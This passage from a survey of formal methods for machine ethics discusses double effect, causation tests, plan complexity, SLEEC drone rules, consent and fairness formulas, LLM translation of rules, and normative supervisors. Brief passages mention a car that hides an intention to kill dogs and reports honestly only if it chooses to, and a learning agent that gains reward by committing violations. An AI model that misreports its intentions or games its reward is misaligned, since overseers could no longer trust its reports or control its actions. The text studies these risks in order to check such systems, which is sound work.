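*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) represents the agent's mind in more detail. Its language, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends at a given time, and for dyadic obligation. It also describes how events start and end "fluents", facts that can change over time, such as a person being dead.

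Researchers use modal operators for knowledge and intention because treating either as an ordinary predicate leads to false conclusions. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe is the killer. If Moe owns the knife, ordinary logic allows "Moe" to replace "the owner of the knife", which implies that the detective knows Moe is the killer. A modal operator prevents this replacement. The same problem arises with intention, since a bystander can intend to send the tram down the side track without intending to send it down the track where Jones is standing, even though they are the same track.

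An action meets their version of the doctrine if:

- it is not forbidden
- its benefits exceed its harms by more than a chosen threshold, within a chosen period
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect
- no bad effect is a means to a good one
- the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action

They automated every condition except the last, which requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. The first condition is printed with an extra negation sign, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, it allows an action that the program can prove is forbidden.

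One test for whether f is a means to g removes objects, whereas HERA changes the truth value of an event. The program deletes from its knowledge everything that mentions an object involved in f, then checks whether g still comes about. A stone hitting a window is a means to breaking it because the window stays whole without the stone.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object. Suppose an injection hurts a patient and cures her. The pain is only a side effect, but it involves the patient, and without the patient there is no cure. The test therefore classifies the pain as a means. HERA correctly classifies it as a side effect if the mechanisms are `pain := inject` and `cured := inject`, because setting `pain` to false leaves the cure in place.

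Removing objects works better than removing facts in the case of the man on the footbridge. One might object that his body stops the tram and that his death is only a side effect. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) represents his position and his death as a single fact, that the man is dead on the track. Removing that fact lets the tram hit the five, so his death counts as a means. But if a designer split it into "the man is on the track" and "the man is dead", removing only his death would leave the tram blocked, and the program would no longer count killing him as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid this by removing the man altogether.

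They tested the system on two tram cases in which two people are in danger instead of five. Each death had a utility of −1 and the threshold was 0.5. The program approved switching the tram. It rejected pushing the man solely because his death was a means. Each simulation used 38 or 39 formulas and took about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. Checking the ban and the intentions took 0.57 seconds for both cases together. Checking for harmful means took 0.49 seconds for the switch and 0.055 seconds for the push.

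Speed was therefore no obstacle in these small examples. But the researchers, not the program, supplied the agent's obligation to save the two people. The program derived the matching intention from a rule that agents intend what they know they ought to do. It found no intention to kill the man because the researchers had supplied no obligation that implied one.

This matters for a related principle, the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows a harmful means that the agent does not intend. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their system also covers this doctrine. But simply dropping the condition on means would permit pushing the man, because the push failed only that condition. To reject the push based on intentions alone, the program would need a rule that someone who intends an end also intends the means they choose.

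Intentions also make existing machines harder to check. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Only the other car satisfies the doctrine of double effect, although both have the same utilities and options and act the same way. Checking a car therefore requires access to its intentions, and its inputs and outputs alone do not reveal them. The car could report its intentions, but this works only if the reports are honest.

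### When either of two causes is enough

The but-for test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs. Lindner and Bentzen give the example of someone who shoots a person already dying of poison. The victim would have died without the shot, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death. "The shot or the poison" is a but-for cause, but HERA accepts only single events as causes.

The smart home's mechanism for seeing has the same form, people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight. By day, the lights are not a but-for cause of people seeing, which is correct if they make no difference. But suppose it is night and the home has two lamps, each bright enough on its own:

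people_can_see := lamp1_on ∨ lamp2_on

Suppose each lamp has a utility of −1 and safety is the only intended consequence. With one lamp on, the lamp is a harmful means to safety, so the home may not evacuate its residents. With both on, switching off either one alone makes no difference to safety, so neither is a means to anything. The total utility is 10 − 2 = 8 and all five conditions hold, so the home may evacuate them.

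The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has developed more elaborate definitions of causation for such cases, and Lindner and Bentzen refer readers to them. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) expresses a definition of actual causation in answer set programming, the method Ganascia used for the dispute about lying. A machine that uses a fuller definition has to check more than one change at a time, which takes more computation.

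### The cost of judging a whole plan

Judging a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, is harder than judging a single action because judging each step separately can give the wrong answer. A utilitarian machine that did this, for example, would reject a harmful first step even if it made a much larger benefit possible later. Lindner and colleagues therefore define several principles for whole plans, in a language that also includes events the agent does not control, such as the tram moving forward.

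They call a fact a means to a goal if the plan no longer achieves the goal once one deletes that fact from the effects of some subset of the plan's actions. To explain why the program has to consider subsets, they describe a plan that makes an object in a room visible by switching on an electric light and lighting a candle. Each action makes the room bright, so the object stays visible if one deletes "the room is bright" from the effects of only one action. Deleting it from both leaves the object in the dark, so brightness is a means.

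The program may have to try deleting every subset of an effect's occurrences, because deleting all of them at once can hide the difference they make. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting both presses leaves the light in the same final state, so they seem to make no difference, but deleting only one reverses that state. If a fact occurs as an effect 20 times in a plan, there are 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million.

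This definition still does not cover the two-lamp case, because it removes one fact at a time, and "lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" are different facts. A designer can fix this by recording the harm as a single fact, such as "a lamp is on", that either action brings about.

Lindner and colleagues worked out what each principle permits in the two tram cases and how hard it is to check a given plan.

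| Principle | Switching the tram | Pushing the man | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden | Polynomial |
| The plan reaches the best possible final state | Permitted | Permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| The plan causes no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| The plan leaves no harm that another plan could prevent | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
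| The plan uses no harm as a means | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |

Polynomial running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which is usually manageable. For a co-NP-complete problem, one counterexample is enough to prove a plan impermissible, and a program can verify it quickly. The counterexample here would be a subset of effects whose removal makes the goal fail. But when there is no counterexample, no known method always avoids an exponential search. PSPACE-complete problems, which include planning itself, are at least as hard.

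The fourth principle in the table is a version of Asimov's first law. It also forbids doing nothing in both tram cases, because the agent could have prevented the five deaths. Therefore, no plan is permissible in either case.

Double effect is easier to check than utilitarianism, even though it has more conditions. Four of its conditions can be checked in polynomial time, and the hard one, on harmful means, concerns only the plan being judged. A utilitarian machine has to check that no other plan could reach a better state. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) shows how quickly the number of comparisons grows. If a plan contains at most two actions, chosen from n without repeats, there are n(n + 1)/2 plans to compare, or 210 for 20 actions. This count ignores the order of actions, which often affects the outcome. Without the limit of two, an exact method takes time on the order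 of 2ⁿ.

The results of Lindner and colleagues concern checking whether an existing plan is permissible. Finding a permissible plan takes further computation, because the machine also has to generate a plan and, if it fails the check, look for another.

A verdict is more useful if the program can also explain it. Double effect gives two separate reasons against pushing the man off the footbridge, because the push is bad in itself and his death is a means. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) extends this work by deriving the facts that are necessary or sufficient for a verdict. If a plan is impermissible because it involves a lie, the program can identify "lying is bad" as the reason. A list of every failed condition would have been a useful check on the smart home's model.

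These complexity results describe the worst case, and ordinary situations may be much easier. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) proves that deciding whether an act harms someone, using a fuller definition of causation than the but-for test, is DP-complete. Such a problem has two parts. Here, the program must find an example that meets the conditions for harm and prove that the supposed cause includes nothing unnecessary. According to the paper, complexity will probably not be a major obstacle in practice. Even a large policy decision with many variables usually has symmetries, such as thousands of people affected in the same way, which a program can use to shorten the search.

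## From a situation to a formula

A prover works only with the formulas it receives. A robot on a ward starts with a camera image, a reading from a heart monitor and perhaps a nurse's spoken request. Before a program can derive anything about disclosure, someone or something has to supply three inputs:

- A description of the act. The robot may be "disclosing a record" or "answering a doctor's question", and both may be true.
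- Facts and causal laws, such as whether there is an emergency and whether the doctor would treat the patient faster with the record.
- The meaning of the predicates. If a rule forbids harm, someone has to decide whether embarrassment counts.

The logic places almost no limits on these choices. If a designer replaced "Harm" with "Blue" in every formula, every proof would still be valid.

### One murder, two descriptions

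In Olson's murder case, Karli kills Jan, her rival for a job, to get the job and hold it securely. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* notes that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is also a true description of her act, and that the test might permit the act under this description. The preprint doesn't work through the example, but its rule for universal laws shows how this could happen if the rule of willing that condemns nearly every maxim is repaired first.

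If the act is "murder Jan", the maxim leads to a contradiction because its universal law has one of Karli's own rivals murder her.

If we now call the collection of cells c and describe the act as "destroy c", the name c appears in the act but not in the purpose, so the program replaces it with "something". The universal law becomes "everyone who wants a secure job over a rival destroys some collection of cells". People satisfy this law whenever they wash their hands, without anyone murdering Karli, so the contradiction disappears.

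Adding the fact that destroying c kills Jan does not help, because c no longer appears in the universal law. The designer would have to write "all the cells of Jan" instead. Since Jan also appears in the purpose, under the law everyone would then destroy all the cells of their rivals. If the designer also added the fact that this kills people, the program could derive the contradiction again. The verdict therefore depends on wording the designer chose before running the program.

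Olson compares the problem to the tragedy of Oedipus, who killed a man without knowing he was his father. Olson also cites the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill, who argue that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement. FULL was meant to reduce how much moral intuition people have to build into a machine, but Olson concedes that it may not remove the need entirely.

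Singh assigns this step to a separate "input parser" that turns a real situation into a maxim, and leaves building one to future work. In one example, a military drone could bomb a weapons factory, with the foreseen result that shrapnel would probably injure civilians in the hospital next door. Singh's maxim is to bomb a factory next to a hospital in order to end the war soon. If a parser left out "next to a hospital", the description would still be true, and the prover could not detect the omission.

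### Rules that people write

People can write the inputs for a particular machine. Researchers at the University of York and elsewhere have developed SLEEC rules, the format with "unless" clauses, for this purpose. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe a language for such rules that they designed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who found its "unless" clauses easier to read than "if … then … else".

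A specification starts with definitions of events, such as a camera starting, and measures, such as the air temperature. The rules follow, and can use only the events and measures that the designers have defined. In one example, a drone helps to fight fires:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

When the camera starts, the drone has to sound an alarm. If someone is nearby, it has to fly home instead, because sounding a loud alarm next to a person, probably a firefighter, would be antisocial. But if the air is hotter than 35°C, the designers assume there is a fire close by, and the drone may film without sounding the alarm or flying home.

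Rules can also set deadlines. One rule requires the drone to sound the alarm within two seconds if someone is nearby, so that the person learns of the filming before the drone has recorded much. An "otherwise" clause can add that the drone must go home if it misses the deadline, for instance because its loudspeaker is broken.

A program translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for systems that exchange events over time. A model checker then checks for conflicts, where the drone cannot obey all the rules, and for redundant rules. For example, a rule that requires the alarm but sets no deadline is redundant if another rule requires it within two seconds under the same conditions. Once the designers have fixed these problems, the model checker can test whether a model of the drone complies with the rules. Getir Yaman and colleagues applied the method to the drone and to a robot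 that helps people get dressed.

These checks miss some mistakes because the rules don't include their purpose. The drone is supposed to fly home to avoid sounding an alarm near a person, but read literally, the rule requires it only to fly home. A drone that flew home and also sounded the alarm beside a firefighter would comply. If the designers added a rule against sounding the alarm near people, the model checker could detect that it conflicts with the two-second rule. The designers would then have to decide whether warning people about the camera matters more than sparing them the noise.

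The threshold of 35°C can also indicate a fire when there is none, because the air in Seville may be that hot on a summer afternoon. The drone could then film bystanders without warning them, and a proof that it complies with the rules would still be correct.

### What "unless" attaches to

People can agree on the English wording of a rule and still formalise it differently. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the same drone rule in a system that enforces SLEEC rules during operation. According to the paper, the program evaluates the "unless" clauses from top to bottom, and the last one takes priority. But the printed program treats the second clause only as an exception to the first, which gives a different result when it is hot and nobody is nearby.

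| Person nearby | Above 35°C | If the last true "unless" clause takes priority | In the printed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | No requirement | No requirement |
| No | Yes | No requirement | Sound the alarm |

Both readings are reasonable English. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, curly brackets show which part of a rule an exception applies to, but the person writing the rule has to notice the ambiguity to use them. A prover could find the difference only if someone gave it both versions and asked whether they were equivalent.

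De Sanctis and colleagues want the rules to guide the machine after it leaves the laboratory. Their process has four phases. Experts agree on the rules, analysts formalise and check them, developers build an enforcement component, and the component runs alongside the machine. The component holds the rules as an executable model, receives information about the situation and determines what the machine has to do. Designers can add or remove rules later.

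A proof about a model of a drone does not show that the actual drone behaves the same way. Enforcement during operation closes that gap, but it still depends on the sensors. If the vision software fails to spot a firefighter in the smoke, personNearby is false and the enforcement component requires the alarm.

### Consent as a constraint

Other researchers write rules directly in deontic and temporal logic. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to systems that search people's financial data for signs of mental illness, such as the increased spending that can accompany a manic episode in bipolar disorder. The rules require consent, limit the collection of identifying data and forbid discrimination.

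One rule forbids the system to collect or use a person's data without valid consent:

F((Collect ∨ UseData) ∧ ¬ConsentValid)

Another rule makes consent valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, is adequately informed and acts voluntarily. Adedeji and colleagues gave the rules to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. It found a solution, so the rules are consistent. But in that solution the system collected no data, used no data and had no supervisor. The researchers acknowledge that this solution is vacuous, so they ran further tests. One confirmed that the rules allow data collection when all the requirements are met. In the others, they described violations, such as using data without consent, and Z3 found each one impossible under the rules.

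These last results are weaker than they seem. The researchers had asserted the rules as constraints that always hold, so each test had Z3 check whether a rule and its violation could both be true, which is impossible. A real system can still break a rule that the solver assumes it always follows. To detect a breach, one would have to give the solver a record of what the system did, such as "it collected Adams's bank data on 3 May, when he had not consented". A contradiction between the record and the rules would then reveal an actual violation.

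More searching questions would also have exposed problems in the rules. The one on fairness reads:

O(Responsible(S) → Fair(S) ∧ BiasMitigated(S) ∧ ∀p,t ¬Discriminate(S, p, t))

The formula requires system S to be fair if S is responsible, but no rule requires S to be responsible. A system that discriminates against everyone therefore satisfies the formula as long as "Responsible" is false. An oversight agent could supervise such a system and still meet the stated condition for being ethical. The solver Z3 could have found this case if someone had used it to check whether a system can discriminate and still satisfy all the rules.

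The rule on withdrawal has a different problem. It makes a participant's consent invalid at every time after they withdraw, so someone who left the study in March and gave fresh consent in June could never take part again. The rule is logically consistent, so only a person who knows what withdrawal is supposed to mean would recognise the mistake.

Adedeji and colleagues say that deciding whether a predicate holds requires human judgement. For example, a clinician may have to decide whether someone in a manic episode has the capacity to consent. Their formulas also do not test whether the purpose of the research is ethical, so data that are "necessary" for a harmful purpose still pass the rule on identifying data.

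### Testing predicates against data

If a predicate describes how a program treats people, one can test it against the program's output. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) applied this idea to COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and to a system that predicts loan approvals. They took properties from the data and the systems' predictions and gave them to an automated theorem prover. Both systems satisfied some of the fairness and non-discrimination properties and failed others.

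Such a test can produce a counterexample that anyone can understand. Suppose the property is that a lender's decision must not depend on gender. As a formula, it could be

∀v∀w (SameExceptGender(v, w) → Decision(v) = Decision(w))

where v and w are applications. Two applications that differ only in gender and get different decisions prove that the lender breaks the rule.

A pass is harder to interpret, because if the lender's records contain no two applications that match in everything but gender, the formula is true of those records however biased the lender is. A better test would change the gender on each application and run the program again. Even this test would miss a lender that uses something closely linked to gender, such as a career break.

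Priya T.V. and Rao define a system as fair if it does not consider sensitive attributes. Their footnote describes unfairness more broadly, to include discrimination through proxies and biased data. A lender that ignored gender but penalised career breaks could therefore count as fair under the definition even though it is unfair by the footnote's description.

They also give general axioms about ethical systems, which use □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". With the predicates written out as words, three of the axioms are:

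- Ethical(x) → □Fair(x): an ethical system is always fair.
- ¬□(FairInTraining(x) → FairInUse(x)): fairness in training does not necessarily carry over to use.
- Learns(x) → (◇¬BiasedInTraining(x) ∧ ◇¬BiasedInUse(x)): a system that keeps learning is eventually free of bias, both in training and in use.

The English version of the second axiom is sensible, because real applicants may differ from those in the training data. But □ means "at all times", not "necessarily", so the formula has a different meaning from the English. A natural assumption to add is that a fair system is fair in use.

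1. ¬□(FairInTraining(x) → FairInUse(x)), the second axiom.
2. ◇(FairInTraining(x) ∧ ¬FairInUse(x)), from line 1. At some time, x is fair in training and unfair in use.
3. ◇¬Fair(x), from line 2 and the added assumption.
4. ¬□Fair(x), from line 3.
5. ¬Ethical(x), from line 4 and the first axiom.

Since x can be any system, it follows that no system is ethical. Asking a model finder for a model containing one ethical system would have revealed this. The intended claim was presumably that *some* systems are fair in training and unfair in use, which requires a quantifier over systems.

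An axiom about permission has the opposite problem and permits too much. It is meant to allow an ethical system to perform ethical actions. But under the formula, if a system is ethical, then for every action a, it is permitted that "the system does a, and a is ethical". As in standard deontic logic, this requires an ideal world where both parts are true, which means the system does a in that world. An ethical system may therefore do anything, including refusing a loan because of the applicant's gender. Moving "a is ethical" in front of the arrow would fix this by making it a condition for the permission.

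These slips need not affect the results for COMPAS and the loan system, because Priya T.V. and Rao wrote specific properties for those tests. The third axiom is a different sort of problem, because it is an empirical claim. They use it to prove that a biased system that keeps learning will eventually be free of bias in use. The proof is valid, but the axiom already contains the conclusion. A lender that retrains on its own past decisions may keep repeating its bias. The theorem would also be true of a lender that was unbiased for a single day, since "eventually" requires only one such moment. Researchers can determine whether retraining removes bias by measuring the system over time, but not by using a prover.

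### Translation by language models

People write formulas too slowly for a machine that meets thousands of new situations a day. Language models can produce formulas from ordinary text, and a prover can then check the reasoning. In 2024 Xin Quan, Marco Valentino, Louise Dennis and André Freitas tried this on moral explanations. A language model drafted an explanation of why an act was wrong, and a solver checked whether the conclusion followed. The system could then add missing steps and remove unnecessary ones. The 2026 work that uses LogiKEy to check a language model's inferences continues this approach.

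*ATA* (2025) describes a system that combines learned models with logic (a neuro-symbolic system) and attaches a formal proof to each decision. A language model identifies the people and things mentioned in the free text of a claim and how they are related. The formal part then returns either a counterexample or an "unsat core", a set of statements that cannot all be true together. People can use this record to trace a decision back to the statements behind it.

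The paper warns that the language model can still introduce bias when it extracts the facts. Suppose the claims are for insurance, and the model tends to read clumsy English as an admission of fault. Even if the insurer's rule is fair and the prover always applies it correctly, people who write clumsy English will lose more often, and each of them will receive a valid proof. The proof lists "the claimant admitted fault" as a premise, so a claimant who sees it can dispute that premise, but someone would have to compare many claims to notice the pattern.

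Translating rules carries its own risks. Take the instruction "the robot may disclose the data only if there is an emergency". A hasty translator, human or machine, might produce

e → P d

which is the hospital's permission and forbids nothing. The instruction actually requires

¬e → F d

which is the hospital's ban. Both formulas are well formed and consistent, so neither a syntax check nor a consistency check would flag the first one. A test would, if it asked whether disclosure is forbidden on a quiet ward. With the wrong formula, a model finder can produce a quiet ward where disclosure is permitted. But someone other than the translator should write the test. A language model that misread "only if" in the rule may misread it again in the test.

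In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) suggest a similar division of labour. A language model would draft formal properties from policy documents, formal tools would check the drafts for syntax, consistency and redundancy, and human experts would approve the result. Any guarantee would rest on the approved formulas, not on the model's confidence in them. Adedeji and colleagues suggest a riskier design, in which an oversight agent built on a language model includes the ethical rules in its reasoning. The agent could misapply a rule that Z3 had shown to be consistent, unless a separate solver checked its conclusions.

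### Rules for agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A designer could subtract points for each ethical violation, but the agent may learn to commit violations that earn more points than they lose. A normative supervisor keeps the norms separate from the reward. Emery Neufeld and colleagues introduced one in 2021, using a prover for defeasible deontic logic. The supervisor checks the agent's possible actions against the norms and removes those that violate them. If every action violates a norm, it looks for the least serious violation. They tested it on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which eating ghosts earns points but is forbidden.

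A supervisor that looks only at the next action can let the agent walk into a trap. Entering a corridor may violate nothing, but if ghosts then block both ends, every later move may be a violation. Preventing this requires examining the agent's policy, which determines what the agent does in every state.

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) present two algorithms. One uses model checking to determine whether an agent has the right obligations about its long-term strategy. The other changes an existing policy to meet obligations written in their logic. They argue that trade-offs are easier to see in a logic than in a reward. They demonstrated the algorithms on small grid worlds and on simplified models of neural networks' decision policies. In a grid world, the program has the exact position of everything. A policy for a hospital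 robot would also depend on how well the model's states matched the ward, which the algorithms cannot check.

Drechsler and Plump propose using formal rules throughout a machine's development. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion to build a childlike machine and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. Other researchers have recently revived this idea for language models under the name "model raising", which aims to teach values from the start of training. Drechsler and Plump want to add values in a form that a program can check.

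Their ethical model is a list of properties, each with a priority and a mark that shows whether it is a hard constraint. For each property Pᵢ, vᵢ(a) is 1 if action a violates it and 0 otherwise. The number of violations at priority level Π is

V_Π(a) = the sum of vᵢ(a) over all properties with priority Π

The program compares the two actions level by level, starting with the highest priority, and picks the one with fewer violations at the first level where they differ, much as ETHAN did in 2013. If the actions tie at every level, the program reports that the model does not determine which is better, and a person can decide.

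The illustrative list puts protection of life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, respect for autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. This ranking decides the case of Adams, who refused any disclosure and then had a heart attack. Disclosure violates his autonomy and privacy, but silence risks serious harm. The robot compares the options from the highest value down. They first differ at 90 or above, where silence does worse, so the robot discloses. This requires no emergency exception, and the program can still report that disclosure violated two properties. But the ranking is again fixed, so Adams's reasons for refusing don't affect the decision.

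Since the program counts violated properties and not victims, it can reach alarming verdicts. Suppose a robot can either lie and endanger one person or tell the truth and endanger a hundred. Both options violate the protection of life once. If they also tie at every other level above truthfulness, the program rejects the lie and chooses to endanger a hundred people.

Hard constraints cause a related difficulty because violating one outweighs everything else. The list makes non-discrimination a hard constraint but not the protection of life. Suppose there is one dose of a drug for two dying patients, and the planner produces only two plans: give it to the man because he is a man, or give it to nobody. The program chooses to give it to nobody. A lottery would be better than either plan, but the program cannot choose a plan the planner did not produce.

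Drechsler and Plump built the comparison as a small C program and illustrated it with scenarios. Such errors are easy to find because one can change a priority and run the scenario again. The program cannot check whether its inputs are right. It ranks misleading emotional pressure as worse than honest advice only if something else has already labelled the pressure as manipulation. Drechsler and Plump accept this limit and compare it to a similar one in checking computer chips, where a proof holds only for the modelled design.

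They propose turning the program's verdicts into training examples, feedback or progressively harder exercises, but have not yet reported training a model this way. Training would weaken the guarantee, because a model trained on correct verdicts may still depart from them in a new situation. They note that keeping hard constraints strict during learning remains difficult, and that verifying the inner workings of arbitrary language models is unrealistic with current techniques. Training could also spread a labelling mistake. If the scenarios labelled a certain kind of emotional pressure as honest advice, the program would approve it each time, and the model would learn to use it.
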